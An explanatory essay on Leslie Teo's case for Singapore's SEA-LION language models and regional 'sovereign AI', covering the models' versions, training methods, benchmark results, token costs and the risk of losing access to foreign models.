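# Leslie Teo's case for sovereign and regional AI in Southeast Asia

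## Leslie Teo, AI Singapore and the SEA-LION models

Leslie Teo is an economist from Singapore who directs the AI products of AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme. The best known is SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), a family of large language models. These are programs, like the ones behind ChatGPT, trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. US and Chinese companies make most of the frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Teo argues that Singapore and its neighbours should build their own models as well as use American and Chinese ones. His argument is part of a wider debate about "sovereign AI", a phrase that covers anything from owning every part of the technology to being free to choose between suppliers.

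### From finance to language models

Teo came to AI in mid-career. According to AI Singapore's biography, *Dr Leslie Teo*, he has a doctorate in economics and finance and worked on bank restructuring, public debt and monetary policy at the International Monetary Fund. He also headed the financial surveillance division of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank, and was chief economist of GIC, the sovereign wealth fund, where he oversaw the team that decided how to divide the portfolio among types of asset. In 2019 he became head of data science at Grab, the ride-hailing and delivery company, and later moved to the insurer Great Eastern. In the Tech For Good Institute's *Increasing Southeast Asian Representation in AI*, an April 2024 interview, he said he had taken over product work at AI Singapore about a year and a half earlier. That would be late 2022, around the time OpenAI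 released ChatGPT.

Teo still argues like an economist. In a May 2026 talk reported in GovInsider's *Is AI the next layer of digital public infrastructure?*, he compared SEA-LION to the ports, railways and airports that governments used to build and on which private business then grew. In a Bloomberg interview two months earlier, carried by The Star as *Singapore must train more people to build AI, top official says*, he said the state should treat early-career training as a public good, since firms now do less of it. Both arguments concern things the market undersupplies. He also applies investors' maxims to AI. In *From Labs to Nation-Scale AI Products* (2025), a write-up of a conversation with him by the Thai technology investor SCB 10X, he advises AI developers to bet where they have a lasting advantage and to diversify.

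Teo has also had an international platform since February 2026. He is one of 40 members whom the General Assembly appointed to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for a term ending on 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. Like Teo, some other members work for organisations with an interest in their own AI products, including Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page.

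### AI Singapore and the national programme

AI Singapore began in May 2017. It brings together the country's research institutions with start-ups and companies that make AI products, and is funded by the National Research Foundation, the government's science funder. AI Singapore develops SEA-LION under the National Multimodal Large Language Model Programme, which it launched in 2023 with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency responsible for the digital industries, and A*STAR, the state's research agency. "Multimodal" means that the models should handle speech or images as well as text. The National Research Foundation put S$70 million into the programme. IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme* describes it as a two-year initiative to train researchers and engineers, get companies using the models, and learn enough about how such models work to govern them.

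In *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, a survey of government AI projects, Pablo Chavez (2024) puts the budget for SEA-LION alone at roughly US$52 million. That was about S$70 million at the time, so the figure very probably covers the whole programme. It is unclear how much of it went to SEA-LION, or what funding followed the two years. IMDA's description of the programme, last updated in January 2026, gives no later budget, though the National Research Foundation was still the named funder of the SEA-LION model released that May.

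The money also paid for a second national model. A*STAR's Institute for Infocomm Research launched MERaLiON (Multimodal Empathetic Reasoning and Learning in One Network) in December 2024. It specialises in speech. It transcribes and translates, is designed to recognise a speaker's emotion and intent, and can process speech from people who switch languages mid-sentence, as many Singaporeans do. The languages it covers include Singlish, Malay, Tamil and some Chinese dialects. A dozen companies and public bodies, including the bank DBS, Grab and Microsoft, were the first to join a consortium to find uses for it.

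SEA-LION began with text and has since added images. Under the same name, AI Singapore also shares over a trillion tokens of text in 13 regional languages and dialects, and a set of tests for scoring models on them, according to *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges*, its account of a November 2025 summit. The Indonesian technology group GoTo uses SEA-LION, according to The Star. Some other adopters are at an earlier stage. UN Women is listed as an adopter for a system through which workers in Thailand could file complaints in their own language, but its consultant described a proof of concept that would incorporate SEA-LION once deployed.

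At the same summit, senior minister of state Tan Kiat How described SEA-LION as "a base model grounded in regional context" and said it "is not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards" (Tan, 2025, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*). The government does not present it as a rival to OpenAI's or Alibaba's models.

### How a language model is made

Developers first split text into tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, so that the right token would have scored slightly higher. Trillions of such steps produce a base model, a general model that is not yet very good at following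 instructions but that others can use to build more specialised ones. Pretraining usually accounts for most of the computing cost.

A team without that kind of money can start from someone else's base model if the owner has published its weights (parameters). Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. One way to modify it is continued pretraining, which repeats the same guessing exercise on new text, for instance in Thai or Indonesian. Another is fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that fits the model to a task or style. The most common form of fine-tuning, instruction tuning, uses sample requests paired with good answers.

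AI Singapore also uses distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. In the version it now uses, the small model is trained to match the probabilities the large model assigns to all possible next tokens. These carry more information than the single correct token would, such as when the large model gives two words almost equal probabilities.

Regional text can be a tiny share of a model's training data. Alibaba pretrained its Qwen3 base model on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. For the SEA-LION model built on it, the company added 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, less than 0.3 percent of the original amount, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). This suggests that Alibaba did most of the work, but the percentage is a poor guide to the added text's effect, since text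 with a consistent focus can change a model a good deal when it comes late in training.

Developers who build on a foreign base model usually keep its tokeniser, which splits text into units called tokens. Engineers judge tokenisers partly by fertility, the average number of tokens per word in a given language. A tokeniser designed around English tends to split words in other languages into many tokens, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run in those languages. Teo told the Tech For Good Institute in 2024 that AI Singapore had made its own tokeniser for SEA-LION after testing several approaches. The newest Qwen-based model uses Qwen's tokeniser.

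### The versions so far

AI Singapore dates the launch of SEA-LION to November 2023. The main releases since then:

- Version 1 (November 2023). AI Singapore pretrained it from scratch on 980 billion tokens, in sizes from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters.
- Version 2 (2024). The team took Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and gave it continued pretraining and instruction tuning in the region's languages.
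- Version 3 (November 2024). The base was now Gemma 2, from Google.
- Version 4 (2025). The Qwen edition, of November 2025, used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.
- Version 4.5 (20 May 2026). This came in two editions, one on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and one on Google's much smaller Gemma 4 E2B. It is apparently the newest.

The sizes and methods for the first three are from Chavez. For comparison, Chavez puts GPT-4, OpenAI's best public model when version 1 appeared, at about 1.8 trillion parameters and 13 trillion tokens. Raymond Ng (2025) and 30 co-authors described the project in *SEA-LION*, a technical paper that first came out in April 2025. The release date of version 4.5 is from *Announcement_2026 05 20* by Railey Montalan (2026), a member of the team.

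TechNode's headline about dropping Meta for Alibaba oversimplifies the history. Version 3 already had a Google base, and AI Singapore was still using Google's models alongside Alibaba's in 2026. The larger change came earlier, between versions 1 and 2, when AI Singapore stopped pretraining from scratch and began adapting other companies' models. SEA-LION is a "base model", in Tan's phrase, in the sense that others can build on it, but it has itself been built on foreign models since 2024.

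The local contribution changed again with version 4.5. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the technical description AI Singapore published with the larger edition, reports no continued pretraining. The team instead used distillation from a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, on its own set of regional instructions, followed by model merging, which combines the parameters of separately trained models into one. This training covered English and seven regional languages: Burmese, Indonesian, Filipino, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. The licence allows almost any use, including commercial use. AI Singapore warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves safety alignment to whoever deploys it. IMDA, by contrast, advertises the SEA-LION family as safety-tuned for the region. IMDA's description is some months older and may refer to earlier versions, but a ministry or hospital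 choosing a model would want to know which description applies.

### What "sovereign AI" can mean

Sovereign AI can be broadly defined as AI that a state can build, adapt, run or control without another country's permission. Writers differ on how many of these a state must be able to do. Chavez treats sovereign AI as a policy of having domestic actors develop, deploy and control models, infrastructure and data, and adds that it is sometimes unclear what governments mean by sovereignty.

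A strict reading of the definition requires the whole chain, from chips and data centres to the finished service. SEA-LION has never met that standard, since even version 1, the one trained from scratch, ran on Nvidia chips at Amazon Web Services. A looser reading requires only that a domestic team do the pretraining, as with Japan's Fugaku-LLM or the United Arab Emirates' Falcon models. A still looser one includes adapting a foreign open-weight model, as Taiwan did when it built its TAIDE models from Meta's Llama for about US$7.4 million. SEA-LION moved from domestic pretraining to adapting foreign models within about a year.

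Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, defines the term most loosely. She told an audience in Jakarta in June 2026 that very few countries can build, own and maintain everything. She said they should build up "the autonomy to make smart choices" (Josephine Teo, 2026, *Panel Discussion Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Economic Summit*). By this she meant choosing products for their performance, price, security and resilience, whichever country they come from, and not depending too heavily on any one supplier. A government could do this without training any models, but it would need alternatives to switch to and people who can tell good models from bad ones.

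*Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, a commentary from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, describes a role for regional models. A public service might send hard questions to a frontier model and routine ones to a smaller local or open model, with a substitute ready if either became unavailable. Open models are useful here because local agencies can inspect and adapt them.

Leslie Teo seems to have moved in the same direction. In 2024 he spoke of a "strategic need to develop sovereign capabilities in LLMs". By May 2026, GovInsider reported him calling a model an artifact and saying that the capability around it is what counts, such as the ability to evaluate and fine-tune models. This is a more modest goal than the word "sovereign" suggests. Progress toward it is also harder to check than the number of model releases, because there is no agreed way to measure capability.

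Governments also want sovereign models for different reasons, and Chavez finds four stated aims: protecting national languages, protecting culture, guarding against the loss of foreign technology, and helping the economy. Developing a model may also help a country be heard when others write the international rules. But a domestic model can still make mistakes about its own country's culture. Chavez cites a trial model that Taiwan's national academy released in 2023. It gave the date of National Day as 1 October, which is China's National Day. The developers blamed hallucination and unexpected uses, and Chavez thinks Chinese training data probably made the problem worse.

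### Teo's case

Teo has made the case mostly in interviews, talks and short opinion pieces. His author page at the Singapore newspaper The Business Times, *Leslie Teo*, has two columns, one written with Brian Lim. These formats leave little room to discuss costs or answer critics. Teo also runs the SEA-LION programme, and AI Singapore names him among the team behind version 4.5, so he knows the work first-hand and has a direct interest in its survival.

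Teo repeatedly makes three arguments. He holds that most models learn mainly from Western text and so serve Southeast Asia's 600 million people and their languages badly, a gap that open regional models and data can help to close. He told Bloomberg that countries relying entirely on AI from elsewhere risk having little influence over how it develops or whose interests it serves. He also told Bloomberg, and argues in *Knowing how to use AI is no longer enough* (Lim and Teo, 2026), that courses in using AI are not sufficient and that Singapore needs more people who can build with it.

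## Language data and the aim of complementing the largest models

Teo's first argument starts from the fact that far less training text exists in Thai, Khmer or Filipino than in English. According to GovInsider, he said in his May 2026 talk that there are 35 trillion tokens of English text and under one trillion in all Southeast Asian languages combined. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the more than one trillion regional tokens that AI Singapore alone reports having shared, though English is far ahead on either count. The mismatch may arise because token counts depend on the tokeniser and because AI Singapore includes English and Chinese among the region's languages.

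Teo thinks outsiders cannot close this gap. "It has to be done by Southeast Asians," he told a Fortune conference, as Austin reported in *AI can help bridge Southeast Asia’s 1,000 languages* (2024). He also asked Context, a news site, whether anyone wanted to "force every person in Southeast Asia to adapt to the machine" by working in English.

Early chatbots' weakness in regional languages supported Teo's case. Elina Noor and Binya Kanitroj's *Speaking in Code* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) cites a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT to translate 30 sentences. It got 28 right from Indonesian into English and 19 from English into Indonesian. With Sundanese, a language of western Java, it got nine right into English and none from English.

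SEA-LION also began with mostly English text. Teo told Context that the first version's training data was 63 percent English, about 13 percent Southeast Asian languages and 9 percent Chinese. The Southeast Asian share was still large for the time. In Meta's Llama 2, it was under half a percent, according to Noor and Kanitroj.

### What a token costs

A tokeniser designed around English tends to need more tokens to express the same content in other languages. *DeepSEA*, a Google Research study by Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026), found that Lao takes 2.3 times as many tokens as English with the tokeniser of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and almost seven times as many with that of OpenAI's GPT-5. If a ten-word English message came to 12 tokens, a fertility of 1.2 tokens per word, the same message in Lao would come to about 28 tokens with Gemini 3 Pro's tokeniser and 84 with GPT-5's.

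Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, so at the same rate a Lao speaker would pay 2.3 or 7 times what an English speaker pays for the same content. The Lao speaker would also wait longer, because models write one token at a time, and the model could take in less content at once. A model with a 128,000-token limit has room for about 107,000 English words at a fertility of 1.2. In Lao, it has room for the equivalent of about 46,000 English words at the lower ratio and 15,000 at the higher one.

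The penalty falls mainly on languages with their own scripts, such as Burmese, Khmer and Lao. Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese use Latin letters and need about as many tokens as English with every tokeniser Han and colleagues compared. The gap between Google and OpenAI shows that a frontier developer can fix much of the problem.

SEA-LION has meanwhile become less efficient at tokenising some regional languages. AI Singapore built version 4.8, released in September 2026, on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models and kept Nvidia's tokeniser. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that this tokeniser produces about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the previous SEA-LION tokeniser, and concludes that extra training text cannot fully make up for this.

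### Data, tests and a base model

Teo told Context that SEA-LION was meant to "complement" the big models, not compete with them. In GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, Mark Pereira, who runs partnerships for AI Singapore's products, describes it as a regional layer on top of open models built elsewhere. He does not expect it to suit every purpose.

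In his May talk, Teo divided SEA-LION into data, benchmarks and a base model. For years, he said, the region's developers tested their systems on English benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) because no others existed. Public money paid for the missing pieces, which is why he compared them to ports and railways.

The comparison suits the data and the tests well. Many businesses can share a cleaned collection of Khmer text, but few could earn enough from it to pay for making it. It is easier to share than a port, since an extra user takes up no room. The comparison suits the base model less well. A railway lasts for decades, while AI Singapore has changed the model underneath SEA-LION at least once a year. Google and Alibaba also give away strong open models, so it is hard to argue that the market undersupplies them. Even tests now have a private supplier, since Google paid professional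 translators to produce much of *DeepSEA* and published the result.

### Who uses it

The most detailed example comes from NHG Health, one of Singapore's public healthcare groups, which was developing a voice bot for patients. Kevin Kok, its head of digital services, said at the event where Teo spoke that elderly callers mixed English with Mandarin, dialect and Singlish, and that even the most powerful models could not handle the mix. The group could not afford to train its own model, but with SEA-LION the team could go straight to fine-tuning for healthcare.

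This is what Teo means by infrastructure, though GovInsider doesn't give error rates or the number of calls. Kok was also comparing SEA-LION with training a model from scratch. The team could presumably have fine-tuned Google's or Alibaba's open models instead, but it is unclear whether it tried.

GoTo added SEA-LION to its AI system in early 2024, Malay Mail (2025) reported. Its chief data officer, Ofir Shalev, called training from scratch "often prohibitively expensive". GoTo later built an Indonesian model, Sahabat-AI, from SEA-LION, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*. GoTo uses Sahabat-AI to interpret searches on its food delivery service, and a larger share of searches now end in an order, according to DealStreetAsia's *Indonesia’s GoTo, Indosat launch updated version of AI model Sahabat-AI*. However, the comparison was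 with keyword search, and the updated Sahabat-AI may no longer derive from SEA-LION.

Overall use is harder to judge. Google DeepMind says millions of people use SEA-LION, presumably including customers of services like GoTo's. Developers had downloaded it about 235,000 times by May 2025, but one team can download a model many times and never use it. On GitHub, where programmers share code, SEA-LION had 282 stars (a kind of bookmark) in late 2024, compared with 27,500 for Llama 3. Noor and Kanitroj, who collected these numbers, treat them as a rough sign of interest.

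### Test scores

Ng and colleagues give the fullest account of how AI Singapore adapts a model. They ran small trials of 10 billion tokens each to find the best mixture of text, and settled on 55 percent Southeast Asian languages, 25 percent English and 20 percent computer code. They included English partly to keep the models from forgetting what they already knew. They then continued pretraining two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion, on 200 billion tokens. After that, they trained the models on 16.8 million pairs of instructions and answers, and merged them with related models in several rounds.

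The team evaluated the models on SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages. The Llama-based model scored 61.84, up from 41.48 for Llama itself, and the Gemma-based model scored 69.35, up from 55.33 for Gemma. Two other regional models, Sailor2 and SeaLLMs, scored 43.13 and 39.19. The team's models also had higher average scores on English tests than the models they were based on.

The Gemma gain may be smaller than it looks. The paper lists ten component scores beside each average, and SEA-LION leads by less than four points on a simple mean of those scores. It is unclear why the paper's averages are so much further apart. Unmodified Gemma was ahead in Indonesian and Thai conversation. The comparison also covered only models under 10 billion parameters and only four of the 11 languages SEA-LION supported, with Burmese, Khmer and Lao among those left out.

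AI Singapore runs SEA-HELM itself. Yosephine Susanto, William Tjhi and several others co-wrote both the SEA-LION paper and Susanto and colleagues' *SEA-HELM* (2025). The tests have several strengths. Native speakers help write them, the prompts are in the language under test, and in the instruction-following test a correct answer in the wrong language counts as a failure. But a developer that designs its own tests knows how they are scored, and may train its models for them without meaning to.

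Each score runs from 0, which is no better than guessing, to 100. AI Singapore (2025) gives every language equal weight in the overall average, so Burmese counts as much as Indonesian, which has many times more speakers.

In late 2025 AI Singapore announced that the Qwen-based version 4 had come first on SEA-HELM among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model*. That comparison excludes every closed model, including those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and the largest open ones, such as the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model from which AI Singapore later distilled version 4.5. A buyer also can't tell from the ranking how much of the score came from Alibaba's original model.

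The larger SEA-LION version 4.8 model, with 120 billion parameters, scored 63.44 in September 2026, against 49.30 for the Nvidia model it was built on. Burmese and Tamil account for about three-fifths of the gain. Nvidia's model scored 4.98 in Burmese, close to guessing, and SEA-LION raised this to 31.35. Tamil rose from 21.83 to 56.35, while Indonesian, already strong, gained only 2.3 points. Filipino rose by four points even though the continued pretraining included no dedicated Filipino text. The smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, gained about five points overall.

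These gains took little computing power by the standards of the field. Continued pretraining of the larger model took less than eight days on 32 Nvidia chips. The breakdown by skill needs some care because each of the five models has the same Indonesian score for conversation as for text generation, which looks like a copying error.

### Comparison with frontier models

*SEA-LION-v4.8* compares the new models only with Nvidia's. The best evidence on frontier models comes from Han and colleagues, who tested models in 12 Southeast Asian languages on school mathematics, science questions, reading comprehension, summarising and translation. They included two older SEA-LION models, both based on Google's Gemma, and the unmodified Gemma models of the same size. The table gives average scores for the eight languages with the least training data: Burmese, Cebuano, Ilocano, Javanese, Khmer, Lao, Malay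 and Sundanese.

| Task | Gemma 2, 9B | SEA-LION v3, 9B | Gemma 3, 27B | SEA-LION v4, 27B | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (% correct) | 61.2 | 70.0 | 83.6 | 83.8 | 96.4 |
| Science (% correct) | 53.2 | 57.1 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 86.1 |
| Reading (overlap with right answer) | 57.1 | 65.2 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 81.7 |
| Summaries (overlap with reference) | 21.2 | 27.2 | 29.7 | 28.8 | 36.2 |
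| Translation (errors, lower is better) | 11.6 | 9.3 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 3.5 |

In version 3, AI Singapore's training clearly helped, bringing a 9-billion-parameter model roughly level with an unmodified Gemma 2 three times its size. By version 4 the benefit had almost gone, even though the Gemma-based model had received continued pretraining on about 500 billion tokens in 11 languages, according to *OpenSeal* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026). The most likely reason is that Google had improved Gemma's ability in these languages in the meantime. Han and colleagues still call regional training "a vital strategy", a stronger claim than these numbers support. Together with the Nemotron results, the numbers suggest that regional training helps when the original model is weak in a language and adds little otherwise.

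Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's cheaper, faster line of models, beat SEA-LION on every task. The gap was narrower in Thai, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Filipino, where Gemini scored 96.5 in mathematics to SEA-LION's 92.7. Claude Sonnet 5 also beat SEA-LION on every task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna fell behind SEA-LION only in reading, mostly because it paraphrased answers it should have copied word for word. Gemini 3 Flash solved over 92 percent of the mathematics problems in each of the 12 languages, including Sundanese, which ChatGPT had failed at a few years earlier.

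Teo raised with Context the question of who has to adapt to whom, and frontier models also do better by that measure on these tasks. SEA-LION version 4 wrote better summaries in the eight low-resource languages when researchers told it to summarise in English before translating. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned about mathematics almost equally well in English and in the local language.

Google wrote this benchmark and a Google model scored highest on it, but the questions are public, so anyone can repeat the test. A more serious limitation is that most of the questions are translations from English, which may favour models trained on translated text. None of the questions tests knowledge of local customs or the mixed speech of NHG Health's callers. Twelve languages are also a small fraction of the more than 1,200 spoken in the region.

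The doubt about small regional models is largely justified for ordinary tasks in the main languages. Someone who can send text to Gemini has little reason to prefer SEA-LION for its quality. SEA-LION can run on local machines for users who need that for privacy or cost, and the Qwen-based version 4 fits on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. But unmodified open models can also run locally.

Culture is the most promising exception. The larger version 4.8 model scored higher than Nvidia's on the cultural tests in all seven languages. In Indonesian, for example, it scored 67.85, compared with 48.82 for Nvidia's. AI Singapore's paper does not report how Gemini or Claude does on the same questions, which is the comparison that would matter most to Teo's argument.

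### What language data leaves out

Noor and Kanitroj argue that text in a local language does not necessarily contain local knowledge, a problem that higher scores would not solve. Balinese historical writing treats as valid record much that a Western reader would consider myth, so a model that has learned Western ideas of history may translate every word and still misread the text. The Malay word for sovereignty, *kedaulatan*, comes from a term for the mystical authority of a ruler, while the English word suggests a bounded territory. Some indigenous communities had no words for greenhouse gas emissions until people collecting language data helped to coin them, so the resulting text expresses outside ideas in the community's language.

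More data can also bring more bias. Singlish appears mostly on social media, so a collection of it may lean against the establishment, while published text in countries with strict censorship tends to favor it. When Context asked the models about Suharto, Indonesia's former president, SEA-LION's answer focused on his achievements, while those from Llama 2 and GPT-4 mentioned his human rights record. This was one question to an early version, but it shows how a model can reflect regional sources accurately and still mislead. Teo replied that Western models have a "West Coast American bias" and that SEA-LION was only meant to "rebalance" it.

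This weakens the inference that collecting more regional text will make a model represent the region, but it does not favour frontier models, which learn from the same kinds of text. Noor and Kanitroj want historians and anthropologists involved, and ask whether some of the money would do more good teaching people their own languages. They do not oppose local models as such. In *Local AI models will live and die by the quality of their data sets* (2025), Noor called Malaysia's ILMU model "an impressive achievement".

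The best reply to both doubts is that the data and tests can remain useful after any one model is replaced. AI Singapore used the same collection of regional instructions, SEA-Instruct, to train SEA-LION 4.5, based on Qwen, in May 2026 and SEA-LION 4.8, based on Nemotron, in September. A ministry can use the SEA-HELM tests to choose a model, even if it chooses Gemini. Frontier developers can use the data too. According to Computer Weekly, AI Singapore and Google have built Aquarium, a platform where anyone can contribute or browse data. If this data improved the next Gemini's Khmer, SEA-LION would lose users, but Teo would get the "better representation of us" that he told Context he wanted.

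The data's lasting value depends on who wrote it. Google's and Alibaba's models generated 5 million of the 7.3 million instruction pairs in the second round of training that Ng and colleagues describe. Any developer with access to those models could produce similar pairs, and the pairs may pass on the foreign assumptions that SEA-LION is supposed to correct. Work such as KALAHI is harder to replace. AI Singapore wrote this set of questions, now part of SEA-HELM, with native speakers in the Philippines to test whether a model responds appropriately in situations that Filipinos are likely to face.

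## Dependence on foreign models and how far SEA-LION reduces it

Teo's second argument is that dependence on foreign models could become a strategic risk if prices jumped or someone restricted access. In his May 2026 talk, he said that AI access may look cheap at US$100 because of subsidies, and raised the possibility of the price jumping to US$5,000. GovInsider's paraphrase doesn't specify what the US$100 buys, so the example is more an illustration of a fifty-fold rise than a forecast.

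Teo's case for investing in Singapore's own AI does not rule out foreign models. Choosing what to invest in at home, he said, "is not actually saying that you don't want to use other things". In the SCB 10X conversation, he similarly advised companies to use the best tools from anywhere but keep strategic capabilities and critical data under their own control.

The price example seems to conflict with one of Teo's own columns, which notes that the cost of AI is "falling dramatically", according to a caption in The Business Times. Both could be true, because the cost of a given level of quality can fall while companies charge more for their best models to recover their investment. Zenobia Chan writes in The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026) that this kind of two-tier market may emerge.

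Open models limit how much a price rise can hurt. Suppose a ministry pays US$100 for a service, the price goes up to US$5,000, and an open model that does the job almost as well would cost US$300 to run. The ministry would switch, so the rise would cost it US$200, not US$4,900. But any good open model would give this protection, including plain Qwen or Gemma. A price rise usually leaves some time to switch, which a sudden loss of access does not.

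### Restrictions on access in 2026

On 12 June 2026, a month after Teo's talk, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to bar all foreign nationals from its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, so the company switched off both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government feared that hostile users could get round the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass technique it had seen revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

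In late June, the US government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Foreign customers had to wait longer. Anthropic announced the following week, on 30 June, that it was restoring access worldwide.

The episode supports Teo's warning, since customers in Southeast Asia had no notice and no say. But the suspension lasted only 18 days, and Anthropic's other models kept working, as did OpenAI's and Google's. A Singaporean bank could have switched to one of them the same day if it had designed its systems for that. For most customers, a second supplier would have been a better remedy than a local model. An order covering every American frontier model would be far more serious, but the United States has not issued one.

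On 16 November the United States announced a measure that would require companies in Singapore and four other countries to obtain US licences for advanced computing chips, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026). The measure also affects Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand and aims to close a loophole used by Chinese firms, according to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026). Singapore's government responded that it does not condone companies using their links with the country to evade other countries' laws, Ang (2026) reported in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*.

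Chinese companies also get American models through Singapore. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both American companies confirmed they supply the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. If Washington decided to stop this as well, it might restrict access to models in Singapore in particular. This makes the risk harder to dismiss than the June order alone would suggest.

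### Local models as insurance

Teo's argument resembles a case for buying insurance. The calculation that follows is an illustration and not Teo's own. As insurance, a local model is worth its cost if

*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of losing access to foreign models in a given year, *L* is the loss if nothing replaced them, *s* is the share of that loss the local model would prevent, and *C* is the yearly cost of the local model.

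The national programme's S$70 million over two years gives a *C* of S$35 million. This is probably too high for SEA-LION alone, since the money also paid for MERaLiON. The table shows how large the loss would have to be for the programme to break even.

| Share of the loss prevented | Break-even loss at a 5% yearly chance | Break-even loss at a 20% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | S$1.4 billion | S$350 million |
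| 25% | S$2.8 billion | S$700 million |
| 5% | S$14 billion | S$3.5 billion |

Singapore's economy produces more than S$700 billion a year, so the threshold in the top row is fairly easy to reach. The S$14 billion in the bottom row is at most 2 percent of annual output, which is a lot to lose from an interruption in AI services.

Which row applies depends on how well SEA-LION can replace the lost model. It could probably keep a routine enquiry service running, but it would be much less useful to a company that relies on a frontier model to write software.

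SEA-LION should also get credit only for the loss it prevents beyond what free alternatives could prevent. If unmodified Gemma could prevent 45 percent of the loss and SEA-LION 50 percent, SEA-LION's contribution is 5 percent of the loss. The test scores in the previous section suggest that the difference between the models is small in Indonesian and large in Burmese and Tamil. Within Singapore, SEA-LION may therefore be most useful as insurance for a Tamil helpline.

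SEA-LION protects against the loss of a foreign model only if organisations have prepared to switch to it. A hospital that has never connected SEA-LION to its systems will get little help from it if it loses its current supplier. Roy Ka-Wei Lee, who wrote the SUTD commentary, wants Singapore to map which critical services depend on which models, and to give the most important ones a fallback model and a way to hand cases to human staff. At the event where Teo spoke, Kevin Kok of NHG Health said budgets should be flexible enough for teams to swap models.

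Insurance against being cut off from foreign models does not have to justify the whole cost of building regional ones, because the same spending also pays for language data and gives engineers experience. But if those are the main benefits, the threat of a cut-off is a weaker reason to build models than Teo's example implies.

### From one base model to several

SEA-LION would be poor insurance if it relied on a single foreign supplier. In the SCB 10X conversation, Teo described three phases of its development. AI Singapore first trained models from scratch to prove that regional data made a difference, then turned to continued pretraining on open models because it was cheaper. In the third phase, under way by December 2025, it was concentrating on smaller, safer models that could run on an ordinary laptop instead of Nvidia's expensive H100 chips.

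SCB 10X adds that the second phase reduced "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of old abilities as a model learns new ones. This is a puzzling advantage to claim over training from scratch, since the risk arises in continued pretraining and a new model has nothing to forget. AI Singapore has also not kept entirely to small models. The larger version 4.8 model is far too big for an ordinary laptop.

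AI Singapore shared the work on the November 2025 edition with a foreign company, Alibaba. Alibaba provided the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B and technical support for the later stages of training, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba’s Qwen Powers AI Singapore’s latest LLM* (2025). AI Singapore prepared the regional data, optimised the model and evaluated it.

Accounts differ on who ran the additional training on regional text. Computer Weekly credits AI Singapore, while TechNode credits it only with supplying data and handling the evaluation. If AI Singapore's engineers did the training, they could more easily repeat it with another company's model and would depend less on any one supplier.

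The partners also released compressed versions that store each parameter in 8 or 4 bits. At 4 bits, 32 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes, so the model fits on a laptop. Someone running it locally could keep using it even if every cloud provider cut them off.

According to GovInsider, by early 2026 SEA-LION had versions built on four families of open models: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus, which comes from Swiss public research institutions. Mark Pereira of AI Singapore said the team would expand this approach, and it has since added Nvidia's Nemotron. The headline of Ho's *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (2026) repeats the claim that SEA-LION swapped Llama for Qwen. That claim leaves out the other model families, but it has some basis, since AI Singapore seems to have built no major version on Llama after version 3.

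### What downloaded weights secure

Critics can fairly object that a model built on Qwen or Gemma is not sovereign. How much this matters depends on what its users would keep if the original developer stopped cooperating.

A ministry that has downloaded the weights can keep running the model on its own machines, and Alibaba cannot switch off that copy as Anthropic switched off Fable 5. The ministry's engineers can also modify the model and test it for faults. But they can learn little from the weights about the text the model was trained on, and most developers do not publish that text. AI Singapore does publish datasets, so users can examine much of what it added.

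Future versions of SEA-LION are less secure, because Alibaba, Google and Nvidia each decide whether to release the weights of their next model, and under what licence. If they all stopped, SEA-LION would still work but would fall behind. AI Singapore could go back to training from scratch, but its one attempt used less than 3 percent as much text as Alibaba used for Qwen3. Using several base models protects SEA-LION if one company changes its policy. It gives less protection if companies generally stop releasing open models, since Apertus is the only one of the five that does not come from a large American or Chinese company.

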